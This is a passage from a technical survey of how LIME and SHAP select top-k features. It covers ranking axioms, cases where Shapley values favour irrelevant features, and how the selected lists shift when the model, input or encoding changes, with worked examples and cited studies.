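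Desirability does not settle the ranking in the running model, because one bracket is positive and the other negative. The paper characterises five ranking rules that all satisfy desirability, and two of them disagree on this model. CP-majority counts how many replacements favour each feature. One replacement favours feature 1 and one favours feature 2, so they tie, and so do features 1 and 3. Lex-cel (lexicographic excellence) compares features by the groups they belong to, starting with the most valuable. All three features belong to the best group, with a value of 8, but only features 2 and 3 belong to the next best, with a value of 5, so they rank above feature 1. Both rules use only the order of the groups' values. The Shapley value also depends on their sizes, and it ranks feature 1 first because a gain of 3 outweighs a loss of 2.

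Most work on social ranking starts from a single ranking of groups. *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals* (2026) extends the theory to several rankings, which resembles the problem of explaining an ensemble. But as the two trees above show, rankings alone cannot recover the order of the summed scores, which limits the theory's use for ensembles.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proposes three requirements for ranking features across retrained versions of a model. A faithful ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger score. A stable ranking is the same for every version, and a complete ranking orders every pair of features. If j has the larger score in one version and k has the larger score in another, no ranking can meet all three requirements. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, and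 a stable ranking must keep that order for both versions, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of them.

Their theorem concerns importance over a whole dataset, but the argument also works for a top-k list. Adding 0.1·z2 to the running model makes features 1 and 2 the top two, while adding 0.1·z3 instead makes features 1 and 3 the top two, so no fixed two-feature list is right for both models. Caraker and colleagues give up completeness and report ties, much like the tie-inclusive list described earlier. For a single model, faithfulness and completeness are compatible. Their definition of faithfulness permits any order for features with equal scores, so it would allow the arbitrary choice between features 2 and 3 that symmetry rules out.

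*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves a related result for counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to an instance that would alter its classification. A method satisfies three basic axioms exactly when it returns every top-ranked candidate under a suitable ranking. Because it keeps all ties for first place, such a method has no fixed k and avoids the problem with symmetry.

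### Nesting as k grows

Most users would expect a longer list of top features to contain the shorter one. Taking the top k features from a finished list of Shapley values guarantees this if the program always breaks ties the same way, because every k uses the same ranking. Each displayed feature also keeps the same score when k changes.

Kernel SHAP's `num_features(k)` option also gives nested sets if the masks are the same, because plain LARS never removes a feature. But the refit changes the scores at every k:

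| k | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A feature that is selected only when k increases can also rank near the top. For 6·z1 + 4·z2 − 5·z3, the option gives scores of 3.5, 1.5 and 0 at k = 2, and 6, 4 and −5 at k = 3. The third feature, z3, enters only at k = 3, where its score is the second largest in absolute value.

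On a fixed sample, nesting can fail under LIME's default only between k = 6 and k = 7, where the selection rule changes. This may have happened to the user whose complaint Lightrun copied. Under the lasso option, nesting can fail at any k, because features that enter the lasso path can later drop out.

Nesting is not always desirable, however. In the running model, a method that looks for the k features with the highest joint value would choose feature 1 for k = 1 and features 2 and 3 for k = 2. It has to drop feature 1 because features 2 and 3 add value only when both are selected.

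### The three procedures compared

In the table, LIME uses unlimited samples and its default selection rule, and Kernel SHAP fits one regression on all masks. "Truncated SHAP" means exact Shapley values with only the top k kept.

| Property | LIME's selection | Truncated SHAP | Kernel SHAP with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value and visible scores add up to the output | No | Only with a row for the remainder | Yes, because of the refit |
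| Interchangeable features are both listed or both omitted | Not if they tie at the cut-off | Not if they tie at the cut-off | Not if they tie at the cut-off |
| Null features stay out | In tables, if at least k scores are nonzero | If at least k scores are nonzero; for signed ranking, positive | If at least k Shapley values are nonzero |
| A feature stays listed if its contributions rise | No | No | No |
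| The top k of a sum follows from the top k of its parts | No | No | No |
| A more desirable feature never loses its place to a less desirable one | No | Only with signed ranking | No |
| A larger k only adds features | Not always from k = 6 to k = 7 | Yes | Yes |
| A larger k leaves the visible scores unchanged | In tables | Yes | No |

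## Whether the top k features are the ones the prediction depends on

A list can have good formal properties and still leave out the features that matter most for the prediction. What "matter" means is also unclear, because a reader may take a top-k list to answer any of three questions:

- Which k features come closest to reproducing the output on their own?
- Which features are enough to fix the output, whatever values the others take?
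- Which features would change the output if someone altered them?

SHAP offers the same ranking for all three. When features interact, the right answers can differ.

### Keeping features and removing them

With k = 2, ranking by Shapley values selects feature 1 and either feature 2 or feature 3 in the running model. The model outputs 3 when only the selected pair is present, but 5 when only features 2 and 3 are present. The full output is 8, so the pair that comes closest to it leaves out feature 1, which has the highest Shapley value.

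Reading the same scores in a different way would not help. Consider a second model, which needs only one of features 2 and 3, as when a door opens with either a key or a code:

f = 3·z1 + 5·max(z2, z3)

Its output for the instance is also 8, and its Shapley values are also 3, 2.5 and 2.5.

| | 3·z1 + 5·z2·z3 | 3·z1 + 5·max(z2, z3) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 3, 2.5, 2.5 | 3, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Pair with the highest output on its own | 2 and 3 (output 5) | 1 and either other (output 8) |
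| Pair whose removal lowers the output most | 1 and either other (by 8) | 2 and 3 (by 5) |
| Drop when one feature is removed | 3, 5, 5 | 3, 0, 0 |

Any rule that uses only the scores must select the same pair for these two models, so it misses the best pair for at least one of them.

The scores match because of a general property of Shapley values. For any value function v, let v*(S) be the drop in output when the features in S are removed from the full set. If we reverse an order of the features, each feature adds to v* exactly what it added to v in the original order. Averaging over all orders therefore gives v and v* the same Shapley values, so the scores cannot distinguish the output that features produce alone from the output lost without them. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) cites earlier work by Dabkowski and Gal that treats the two separately,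 with a "smallest sufficient region" for the first and a "smallest destroying region" for the second.

If the features do not interact, v(S) is the base value plus the scores of the features in S, so the k features with the largest signed scores always give the highest output, though not necessarily the one closest to the full prediction. For f = 5·z1 − 5·z2 + z3 with all three features present, the output is 1, and feature 3 alone reproduces it because the other two cancel. Few users would want a list containing only feature 3, so closeness to the output is not always a sensible goal either.

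When features interact, the k features with the highest scores can raise the output much less than another set of k features would. Suppose ten features raise the output by 10, but only when all ten are present, and an eleventh adds 1.1 by itself. The ten score 1 each and the eleventh scores 1.1. A top-ten list therefore contains the eleventh feature and nine of the others, which together raise the output by 1.1 instead of 10.

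Finding the best set directly takes a lot of computation, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 features out of 100. Adding one feature at a time takes little computation but can fail in the same way as the Shapley ranking. In the running model, this method starts with feature 1, and neither of the other features then raises the output above 3.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, in *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021), use small abstract examples to argue that the Shapley axioms can work against the goals of feature selection. Symmetry can have this effect when features are redundant. In f = 6·max(z1, z2) + 2·z3, features 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores of 3, ahead of feature 3 with 2. Selecting the top two gives an output of 6, while selecting either of them with feature 3 gives 8. *Feature Importance* raises the related objection that it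 is unclear why axioms for feature importance should refer to every possible submodel. For example, someone who will keep ten features has little reason to care what each one adds to a set of two.

LIME's scores differ between the two models in the table. At the default width, feature 2 scores 2.87 in the running model but 2.13 in the second model, where it matters only if feature 3 is absent. As the kernel narrows, the scores approach the drops in the last row of the table. But at the default width, LIME also ranks feature 1 first in both models.

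### Features that are enough to fix the prediction

Research on logic-based explanations defines the second question precisely. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the instance's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

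A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if their values varied while the other features stayed fixed. The relevant features are exactly those that appear in at least one contrastive explanation, so an irrelevant feature is never needed to guarantee the prediction or to change it.

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) construct classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. One classifier has four yes/no features and outputs 1 if exactly two of the first three are 1 and the fourth is 1. As an invented example, a clinic might refer patients if exactly two of three tests are positive and the patient is new. The instance is a new patient with three positive tests, so the output is 0.

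The three positive tests guarantee this output, because the clinic would not refer such a patient, whether new or not. If any one of these results could vary, the output might change. The only abductive explanation is therefore {1, 2, 3}, and feature 4 is irrelevant.

The Shapley values use the average output over all 16 possible inputs, each equally likely. The table shows how much feature 4 adds, depending on how many test results are already known.

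| Test results known | Average output, feature 4 unknown | Average output, feature 4 known | Feature 4 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the four rows is equally likely in a random order, so feature 4 scores their average, 0.17. The scores must add up to 0 − 0.1875, which leaves −0.12 for each of the three tests. Feature 4 therefore ranks first by absolute value even though it is irrelevant, and a top-three list includes only two of the three relevant features.

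The prediction is 0 and feature 4 has a positive score, so feature 4 counts against the prediction. A list of only the features with negative scores, the ones that pushed the output down, would contain exactly the three tests.

But the sign does not always help. *Explainability is Not a Game* describes a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. It predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students it predicts 4 if they study arts and come from a non-urban household, 7 if they study arts and come from an urban one, and 0 otherwise. For an urban honours student in the sciences, honours status alone fixes the prediction at 1, yet the scores are:

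| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Honours student | Yes | 0 |
| Urban household | No | 0.08 |
| Field of study | No | −0.50 |

Honours status scores zero because its contributions cancel. If we know nothing else about the student, learning their honours status lowers the expected number of activities from 1.42 to 1. If we already know that the student studies sciences, learning it raises the number from 0.5 to 1. *Null importance* (2026) points out that, in general, a Shapley value of zero does not imply zero contribution. A top-two list for this student would name the field of study and the household and leave out honours status, the only feature that matters for the prediction.

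The article then changes the predictions for non-honours arts students from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3. Honours status now scores 0.28 and ranks first, although the tree's predictions for honours students have not changed.

### How often irrelevant features rank high

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features. For 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one in at least one instance. Across all functions, this happened in 10% of instances (105,184 of about 1.05 million). In just over 1,500 instances, every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one.

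They also tested classifiers derived from decision trees trained on six public datasets. The next table counts irrelevant features that outranked at least one relevant feature, first anywhere in the ranking and then within the top k. They set k to 2 for the datasets with six features and to 3 for the others.

| Dataset (features) | Instances with an irrelevant feature ranked too high | Instances with one in the top k |
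|---|---|---|
| corral (6) | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| mux6 (6) | 59.4% | 0% |
| 3of9 (9) | 56.6% | 30.9% |
| xd6 (9) | 56.3% | 45.7% |
| mof3710 (10) | 3.1% | 0% |
| par5+5 (10) | 32.3% | 0% |

A short list was often better than the full ranking. In mux6, more than half the instances had features in the wrong order, but no irrelevant feature reached the top two. The result was much worse for xd6, where most of the top three features were irrelevant in about a quarter of the instances.

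These Shapley values are exact, so sampling error does not affect the results. The main uncertainty is how well the percentages generalize. The first experiment weights every possible function equally, but trained models are unlikely to resemble random functions. The second uses small logical problems and treats all inputs as equally likely.

### Scores designed to respect relevance

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes keeping the Shapley formula but replacing the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) develops one of the proposals into an estimator called nuSHAP. The new value function is

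v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the clinic example, each test scores 1/3 and feature 4 scores 0. For the honours student, honours status scores 1 and the other two features score 0.

For a numerical output, someone must also decide how close two outputs have to be to count as the same. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a tolerance δ, so that a set is sufficient if it keeps the output within δ of the instance's. In the running model, where the instance's output is 8, this choice determines the ranking:

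| Tolerance δ | Abductive explanations | Scores of features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 3 to just under 5 | {2, 3} | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 5 to just under 8 | {1} and {2, 3} | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

Feature 1 is tied for first, then irrelevant, then clearly first. A tolerance of 3 could make sense if a lender approves every applicant with an output of at least 5, because features 2 and 3 alone are then enough for approval. Without such a threshold, the tolerance is as hard to justify as LIME's kernel width.

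The new scores also don't depend on the size of an effect once it exceeds the tolerance. For f = 100·z1 + 0.01·z2 with a tolerance of zero, both features are necessary to fix the output, so each scores 1/2. If a model used hundreds of features in this way, they would all get the same score, and a top-ten list would be arbitrary.

Other scores are computed from the abductive explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest ranking features by how often they occur in these explanations, with more weight for shorter ones. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) studies three such measures, two of which come from research on voting power. One of those two, the Deegan–Packel index, gives every explanation an equal share of the credit and divides that share equally among its features. With the explanations {1} and {2, 3}, feature 1 would get 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. All these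 measures require a list of the explanations, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

nuSHAP avoids listing them by sampling random orders of the features and testing whether each set along the way is sufficient. For complex models, it tests only against a sample of inputs, which can be the training data. A set then counts as sufficient if no row in the sample contradicts it. This is a weak test when matching rows are rare. As with conditional averages estimated directly from the training data, all the features score the same if each of the applicant's values occurs in no other row.

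### Are the two notions measuring different things?

One reply to the critics is that a Shapley value measures a feature's average contribution and was not designed to identify sufficient sets. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply, arguing that the scores would mislead people in these cases under any plausible interpretation. It also quotes early work on Shapley explanations, according to which a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would score zero.

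That promise is ambiguous. It holds for a null feature, but feature 4 in the clinic example is not null, because it decides the output for a patient with exactly two positive tests. It stops having an influence only once the three positive tests are known. The score of 0.17 correctly describes the average rise in the expected output when we learn feature 4 at a random point in the order, but it does not explain well why the clinic did not refer this patient.

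*Explainability is Not a Game* says the scores are misleading because they take every subset of features into account and because they use the numerical values of the classes. Users can often avoid the second problem by explaining whether the model predicts a given class, rather than the class number. For the honours student, explaining whether the model predicts class 1 gives honours status a score of 0.5 and the other features zero. This change does not help in the clinic example, where the output is already 0 or 1.

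Relevance also has weaknesses as a standard, because a single exception among millions of inputs makes a set of features insufficient, even if that input could never occur. The Shapley value is less strict because it treats sufficiency as a matter of degree. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* cites work showing that, with the interventional value function, each term in the Shapley formula measures how sufficient a feature is relative to one subset. Strict sufficiency is required if the listed reasons must guarantee the decision, but not if they describe the model's typical behaviour.

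### Predicting what happens when a feature changes

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about methods, such as SHAP, that satisfy additivity and local accuracy and use the average output over the background data as the base value. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near the instance.

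A simple example shows why. Suppose a feature x is spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the instance has x = 2.5. Two models output 0 unless x is between 2 and 3, where they output:

- Model A: 4 + (x − 2.5)
- Model B: 4 − (x − 2.5)

Both models output 4 for the instance and 1 on average, so SHAP gives x a score of 3 in each. But raising x to 2.7 raises model A's output to 4.2 and lowers model B's to 3.8. Someone who sees only the score can't use it to tell the models apart, so if they guess "rises" 70% of the time, they are right about model A 70% of the time and about model B 30% of the time.

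SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from its scores. Sarpong and Commey describe the result too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. The theorem also doesn't imply that SHAP's scores fail to divide up the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, or that SHAP is wrong about every model. In a linear model, for example, a user can tell whether raising a feature would raise the output from the sign of its nonzero score and whether its value is above or below average.

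The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's scores do not add up in the required way, but LIME with its default bins fails on the same example. Both models average 4 in the instance's bin, the third quartile (from 2 to 3), and output 0 outside it, so LIME gives x a limiting score of 4 in each model. The user could detect the difference only by turning off binning, centring the samples on the instance and using a narrow kernel, so that the surrogate follows the local slope.

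To find the effect of a specific change, it is simpler to run the model again. Removing each of 20 features in turn, using a single reference input, takes 21 runs, including one for the original instance. This gives the exact effect of each removal, but doesn't show the effect of changing several features together. In the model with max(z2, z3), removing feature 2 or feature 3 alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 5.

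### Disagreement between methods, and tests with a known answer

Krishna and colleagues, whose interviews showed how much practitioners rely on the top features, also compared explanations of the same predictions. According to Sarpong and Commey, the study covered six attribution methods and four tasks, and the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. That is low, but rank correlation is a poor measure of agreement on the top k. If two methods agree on the first three of ten features and rank the other seven in reverse order, their correlation is only 0.32. If they swap the first two features with the next two, it is 0.90, although their top-two lists share no features. The fraction of features that two top-k lists share measures the overlap directly.

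When the methods disagree, researchers need cases in which they know the relevant features to tell which method is wrong. Man and Chan trained a random forest on a synthetic dataset in which ten features determined the label, ten redundant features were linear combinations of those, and 20 were noise. LIME ranked the same redundant feature first in all 100 runs, while SHAP most often ranked a different redundant feature first.

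Neither choice is necessarily a mistake. A redundant feature combines information from several others, so the forest may rely on it even though it played no part in generating the labels. The experiment did not control which features the trained model used. Retraining on LIME's selection and on SHAP's gave the same test accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.795 for all 40 features.

Létoffé and colleagues avoid this problem by computing relevance from the model's own outputs. They compared the top five features from SHAP and nuSHAP on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, using versions of SHAP that score every feature. Their measure, rank-biased overlap, gives half its weight to the first place and halves the weight at each further place, so two identical top fives score about 0.97. The average overlap ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for the iris flower dataset.

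They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two methods. This is fair for the digits and for one tabular dataset, where the overlap averaged at most 0.08, but too strong for some of the smaller problems. On the two datasets with six features, the averages were at least 0.50 and 0.69, whereas two random orderings of six features would average about 0.30. Ties also lower the overlap, and nuSHAP produces many of them because it gives every irrelevant feature a score of zero. SHAP and nuSHAP use different value functions, so low overlap counts as an error in SHAP only for a reader who wants to know which features determine the prediction.

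## How the selection changes when the model, the input or the encoding changes slightly

A top-k list describes one model, one instance and one way of encoding the features. Lenders retrain their models on new data, an applicant's bank balance changes from week to week, and a data team may replace exact ages with age bands. Any of these changes can put different features on the list, even when LIME and SHAP use enough samples to remove sampling noise.

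### How much change a score gap can absorb

Suppose the outputs of two models on masked inputs, v(S) and v′(S), differ by at most ε for every set S. Then each term of a marginal contribution, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), changes by at most ε between the models, so the contribution changes by at most 2ε. The Shapley value averages these contributions, so it also changes by at most 2ε.

When features are ranked by signed score, any feature i in the top k leads any feature j outside it by at least the score gap. Between the two models, φi can fall by at most 2ε and φj can rise by at most 2ε, so the lead shrinks by at most 4ε. If the score gap is larger than 4ε, i stays ahead of j, and both models have the same top-k set. The same holds for ranking by absolute score, because a score's absolute value never changes by more than the score itself.

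For signed ranking, a gap above 2ε between φi and φj is enough to preserve their order, as with errors from the background data. This is because φi cannot fall by the full 2ε while φj rises by 2ε. For the first to happen, v(S) must fall for the sets that contain both features, and for the second it must rise for the same sets.

In the running model, feature 1 leads features 2 and 3 by 0.5, so it stays first as long as every masked output changes by less than 0.25. This limit can't be higher, because features 1 and 2 tie at 2.75 if we lower the output by 0.25 for the masks with feature 1 but not feature 2, and raise it by the same amount for the masks with feature 2 but not feature 1.

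A small change can alter the top two, however, because features 2 and 3 tie for second place, leaving a score gap of zero. Adding a term as small as 0.001·z2 or 0.001·z3 determines which of them is selected.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* proves a related bound for the whole vector of scores, which moves by at most 2√d·ε in Euclidean distance. With d = 100 features this is 20ε, and that bound alone would allow a single score to change by the full 20ε. The limit of 2ε per score appears as a step in the proof and is far more useful for a top-k list.

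Whether a change to the model counts as small depends on the value function. For two models to get similar interventional or single-reference scores, they have to agree on the masked inputs, many of which never occur in real data. For similar conditional scores, agreement on real inputs is enough. The paper demonstrates this with two logistic regressions that have coefficients 5, 0, 3, 1 and 0, 5, 3, 1. The first two features are identical in the data, so the models make the same prediction for every real input. Their conditional scores were nearly the same, but their interventional and single-reference scores could differ widely. For an instance with all four features equal to 1 and a reference of zeros, the single-reference scores for the log odds are the coefficients, so the two models' top-two lists share only the third feature.

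### Small changes and LIME's selection rules

The same paper treats LIME as a least-squares or ridge fit on all the features. In such a fit, a slight change in the masked outputs changes each coefficient only slightly, but selecting k features introduces jumps. With unlimited samples and the default width, LIME lists features 1 and 2 if we add 0.01·z2 to the running model, and features 1 and 3 if we add 0.01·z3 instead. The full surrogate's coefficient for feature 2 differs by only 0.01 between the two cases, but the user sees a score of about 2.9 for that feature in the first case and no score in the second.

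With the `lasso_path` option, the number of selected features can also change. When asked for two features, LIME returns only feature 1 because of the tie in the original model. Either of the added terms breaks the tie, and LIME then returns two features.

For tables, the library draws the columns independently, so with enough samples a slight change can only swap features that nearly tie at the cut-off. Variants such as DLIME fit the surrogate to real cases, which preserves the correlations between columns. With these variants, a slight change can replace the whole list. Suppose four columns a, b, c and d have equal variance, a is uncorrelated with c, and b is uncorrelated with d. The model is f = 2a + c, and in these data 2a + c always equals 2b + d. With k = 2, a and b tie for the first pick in forward selection, since each alone explains 80% of the variation. Forward selection then adds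 c if it picked a, or d if it picked b, which explains the rest. Adding a tiny multiple of b to the model can therefore change the list from a and c to b and d, although the model does not use d.

### Retrained models and equally accurate ones

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* notes that researchers have deliberately built models that mislead both LIME and SHAP. Ordinary retraining can also change which features rank highest.

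Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained models to predict whether medical shipments went by air or by land and sea. The data had 5,964 shipments and 47 features. They trained each type of model 100 times with different random seeds. For the first 20 runs, they ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP score over 100 shipments and compared the top five for all 190 pairs of runs. The average Jaccard index was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for random forests, but only 0.38 for one of the neural networks. For lists of five, an index of 0.67 means four shared features and 0.43 means three, so two versions of that network typically shared two or three.

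Logistic regression, however, had the most stable full ranking, with an average correlation of 0.92, while the tree-based models averaged 0.76 to 0.79. Most of the 47 features hardly matter to the tree-based models, so the order of those features is mostly noise, which lowers the correlation without affecting the top five.

Balfaqih and Arief also compared six types of model, after averaging each type's scores over the seeds. Across pairs of types, the top five features had an average Jaccard index of 0.44, and the least similar pair shared only one feature. The linear model and the smaller neural networks relied heavily on the destination country, while the largest network and the tree-based models relied more on quantity, price, weight and value. Accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%, and the random forest was significantly more accurate than the linear and neural models, so some of the disagreement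 is between better and worse models.

To rule out a fault in the explanations, they replaced each model's top five features with their average values. This changed the predicted probabilities by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points when they replaced five random features. The models clearly use the features at the top of their lists. But the test cannot show that the fifth feature should rank above the sixth, and many lists differ at that point. They checked their version of Kernel SHAP against exact scores only for the linear model, whose log odds involve no interactions. A regression on masks recovers such scores exactly from any sufficient sample, so the check gives no information about sampling error for the other models.

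Each seed also changed the split between training and test data, so the lists differed partly because they described different shipments. Caraker and colleagues measured this effect. When the test set varied with the seed, they classed the order of 37% of feature pairs as unstable. When they kept the same training and test data for 50 models and changed only the training seed, the figure was 23%. This suggests that most of the instability comes from the models.

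Some models give much more consistent rankings. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) retrained models on data from elite football and found average rank correlations of 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network. These correlations cover the full rankings, though, and the freight data show that such correlations can be poor predictors of how stable the top five are.

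In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied how randomness in neural network training affects explanations. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many models that fit the same data about equally well. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights, only the order of the training data, or only dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They compared explanations for pairs of near-best networks that predicted the same class for the same input. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally gave the lowest overlap between top features. On images, the three sources of randomness differed less. The experiments did not include LIME or SHAP, but one of the four explanation methods tested was occlusion, which, like LIME and SHAP, removes parts of the input.

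Apicella and colleagues also found that varying the initial weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, yet those few disagreed more about individual predictions. An analyst therefore can't judge how stable a list is by counting near-best models.

### Orderings that all good models share

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) proposes keeping only the comparisons on which all good models agree, where a good model is one whose error is within a chosen tolerance. Feature i ranks above feature j only if its absolute score is at least as large in every good model. If two good models disagree, the explanation leaves the pair unordered. It also leaves out any feature whose score is positive in one good model and negative in another.

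In the first example, five neural networks with similar errors explain the same prediction. Four of them rank x2 above x1, and the fifth, which has the second-lowest error, ranks x1 above x2. All five rank both features above x3, and the fourth input is irrelevant to the outcome. The ordering they share therefore puts x1 and x2 at the top without ranking one above the other, so all five networks would give the same top two features but not the same top feature.

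SHAP's additivity makes the comparison fast for random forests, because a forest's score for a feature is the average of its trees' scores. Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 trees to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then considered every forest that contains at least 798 of them. These forests all have an error rate of at most 17%, about three percentage points above the best. To check whether one feature with positive scores outranks another in every such forest, we can subtract the second feature's score from the first's in each tree and average the 798 smallest differences. If the average is positive, no forest of that size or larger can reverse the order.

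For one high earner, all the forests ranked education first and marital status second, but the order of age, occupation and working hours varied between forests. This suggests that the person's top two features don't depend on the forest, but the top three do. However, the ranking leaves out features whose scores change sign between forests, and one of these could have a large score in some forest. Guaranteeing the top two would require comparing them with these features as well.

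Unanimity is required because majorities can contradict one another. If three models rank the features (A, B, C), (B, C, A) and (C, A, B), two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Unanimous comparisons can never form such a cycle, although the requirement may seem too strict, since one model out of 1,000 can remove a comparison. The comparisons also depend on the tolerance, and Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to choose it. A larger tolerance admits more models, so fewer comparisons are unanimous.

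### Slightly different instances

The bound for two models also applies to two instances. Suppose the model's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. With interventional or single-reference scores, moving the instance by a distance r changes every masked output by at most L·r. L·r then replaces ε in the bound, so the signed top-k set stays the same if the score gap is larger than 2L·r.

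For example, if the default risk changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance and two applicants are 0.2 apart, then L·r is 0.02. In the first run of the invented credit example, the gap between the third and fourth features in the signed ranking was 0.20, well above the required 0.04. The gap in the absolute ranking was only 0.05, below the 0.08 required by the general bound of 4ε, so that list might change.

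Such guarantees are often too weak to use, because L has to be at least as large as the model's steepest slope. A logistic regression with coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1 has an L of √35/4, or about 1.48. If the input moves by 0.7, the bound allows each score to change by up to 2.07. Scores for a probability always lie between −1 and 1, so they can't change by more than 2 even without the bound.

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) relaxes the requirement by applying the limit L only to most pairs of nearby inputs. SHAP's scores are then stable for most pairs too. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a similar result for C-LIME, a variant of LIME, with a limit on the scores that does not grow with the number of features. Neither theorem covers the selected set, which can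 still change whenever two scores are close.

Changes in conditional scores are harder to bound when the input changes, because moving the instance also changes the distribution of the unknown features. For example, the plausible levels of debt differ between an applicant who earns 50 thousand and one who earns 60 thousand. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* adds a term to the bound that grows with how quickly that distribution can change. Conditional scores therefore have a weaker guarantee than the other versions when the input changes, but a stronger one when the model changes.

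### Is the explainer at fault, or the model?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, were among the first to test LIME and SHAP on nearly identical inputs. For each instance they searched within a distance of 0.1 for the input that maximised

(change in the scores) / (change in the input)

On artificial data with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network differed considerably between some neighbouring points. For random forests trained on standard datasets, the explanations of some very similar inputs also had very different scores. Adding noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed the predicted probabilities but greatly changed some explanations, and LIME was especially sensitive.

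A high ratio can come from LIME's sampling or from the model itself. LIME normally draws new masks for each input, so the explanations of two inputs that are 0.001 apart might differ by 0.02 by chance, which already gives a ratio of 20. A random forest's output jumps wherever an input crosses one of the trees' splits, so two very close applicants can get different predictions, and their explanations should then differ too.

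A model can also behave differently at two inputs but give the same prediction. For example, f = max(x1, x2) outputs 1 at both (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). With a reference of (0, 0), the Shapley values of x1 and x2 are 0.55 and 0.45 at the first point, and 0.45 and 0.55 at the second. The top-ranked feature should change, because the model outputs the larger input, which is x1 at the first point and x2 at the second.

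With fixed background data, an exact Shapley value can change by at most twice the largest change in any masked output. If a score moves by 0.4, at least one masked output must have moved by 0.2 or more. The model's behaviour did change, although possibly only on inputs that never occur.

LIME's bins, by contrast, can cause a large change on their own. Consider again a linear model and four income quartiles with means of 10, 20, 40 and 90 thousand. If the output rises by 0.01 per thousand, income has a limiting LIME score of zero for everyone in the third quartile. In the fourth quartile the score is

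0.01 × (90 − (10 + 20 + 40)/3) = 0.67

If LIME's bin boundary is at 60 thousand, two applicants on either side of it can have almost the same income and prediction, yet income could be last on one applicant's list and first on the other's. This instability comes entirely from LIME. SHAP gives income a score of about 0.20 for both applicants.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. Their example is an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see the noise in the explanation, while someone studying the objects in the images would want only the features that matter consistently. This seems right, so a user cannot tell from a stability score alone which explanation is better.

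*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) treats changes to the input, to the model and to the explainer's settings as three different tests. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested explanations of logistic regression and naive Bayes models, partly by checking the top five features. LIME was the least robust of three methods, but its scores were the closest to the correct ones, so choosing the most stable method would have meant less accurate scores.

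*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* gives the clearest evidence about the model's role. It trained neural networks to predict wine quality from 11 features, with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small and its output smoother. It computed the Shapley values from all 2,048 masks, so they had no sampling noise. With more weight decay, both the Shapley values and LIME's scores changed less when the input was perturbed, while test accuracy hardly changed. At least part of the instability therefore came from the network and could be reduced without changing the explainer. The paper measured changes in the scores and in the full ranking, so it is unclear how much more stable the top k features became.

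### Copies of a feature

An encoding can change the list even when every real prediction stays the same. Suppose the data contain feature 1 of the running model twice, as 1a and 1b, in the way that a loan application might list both monthly and annual income. The two columns always agree, so a model can divide the effect of 3 between them in any proportion. With a reference in which every feature is absent, the scores are:

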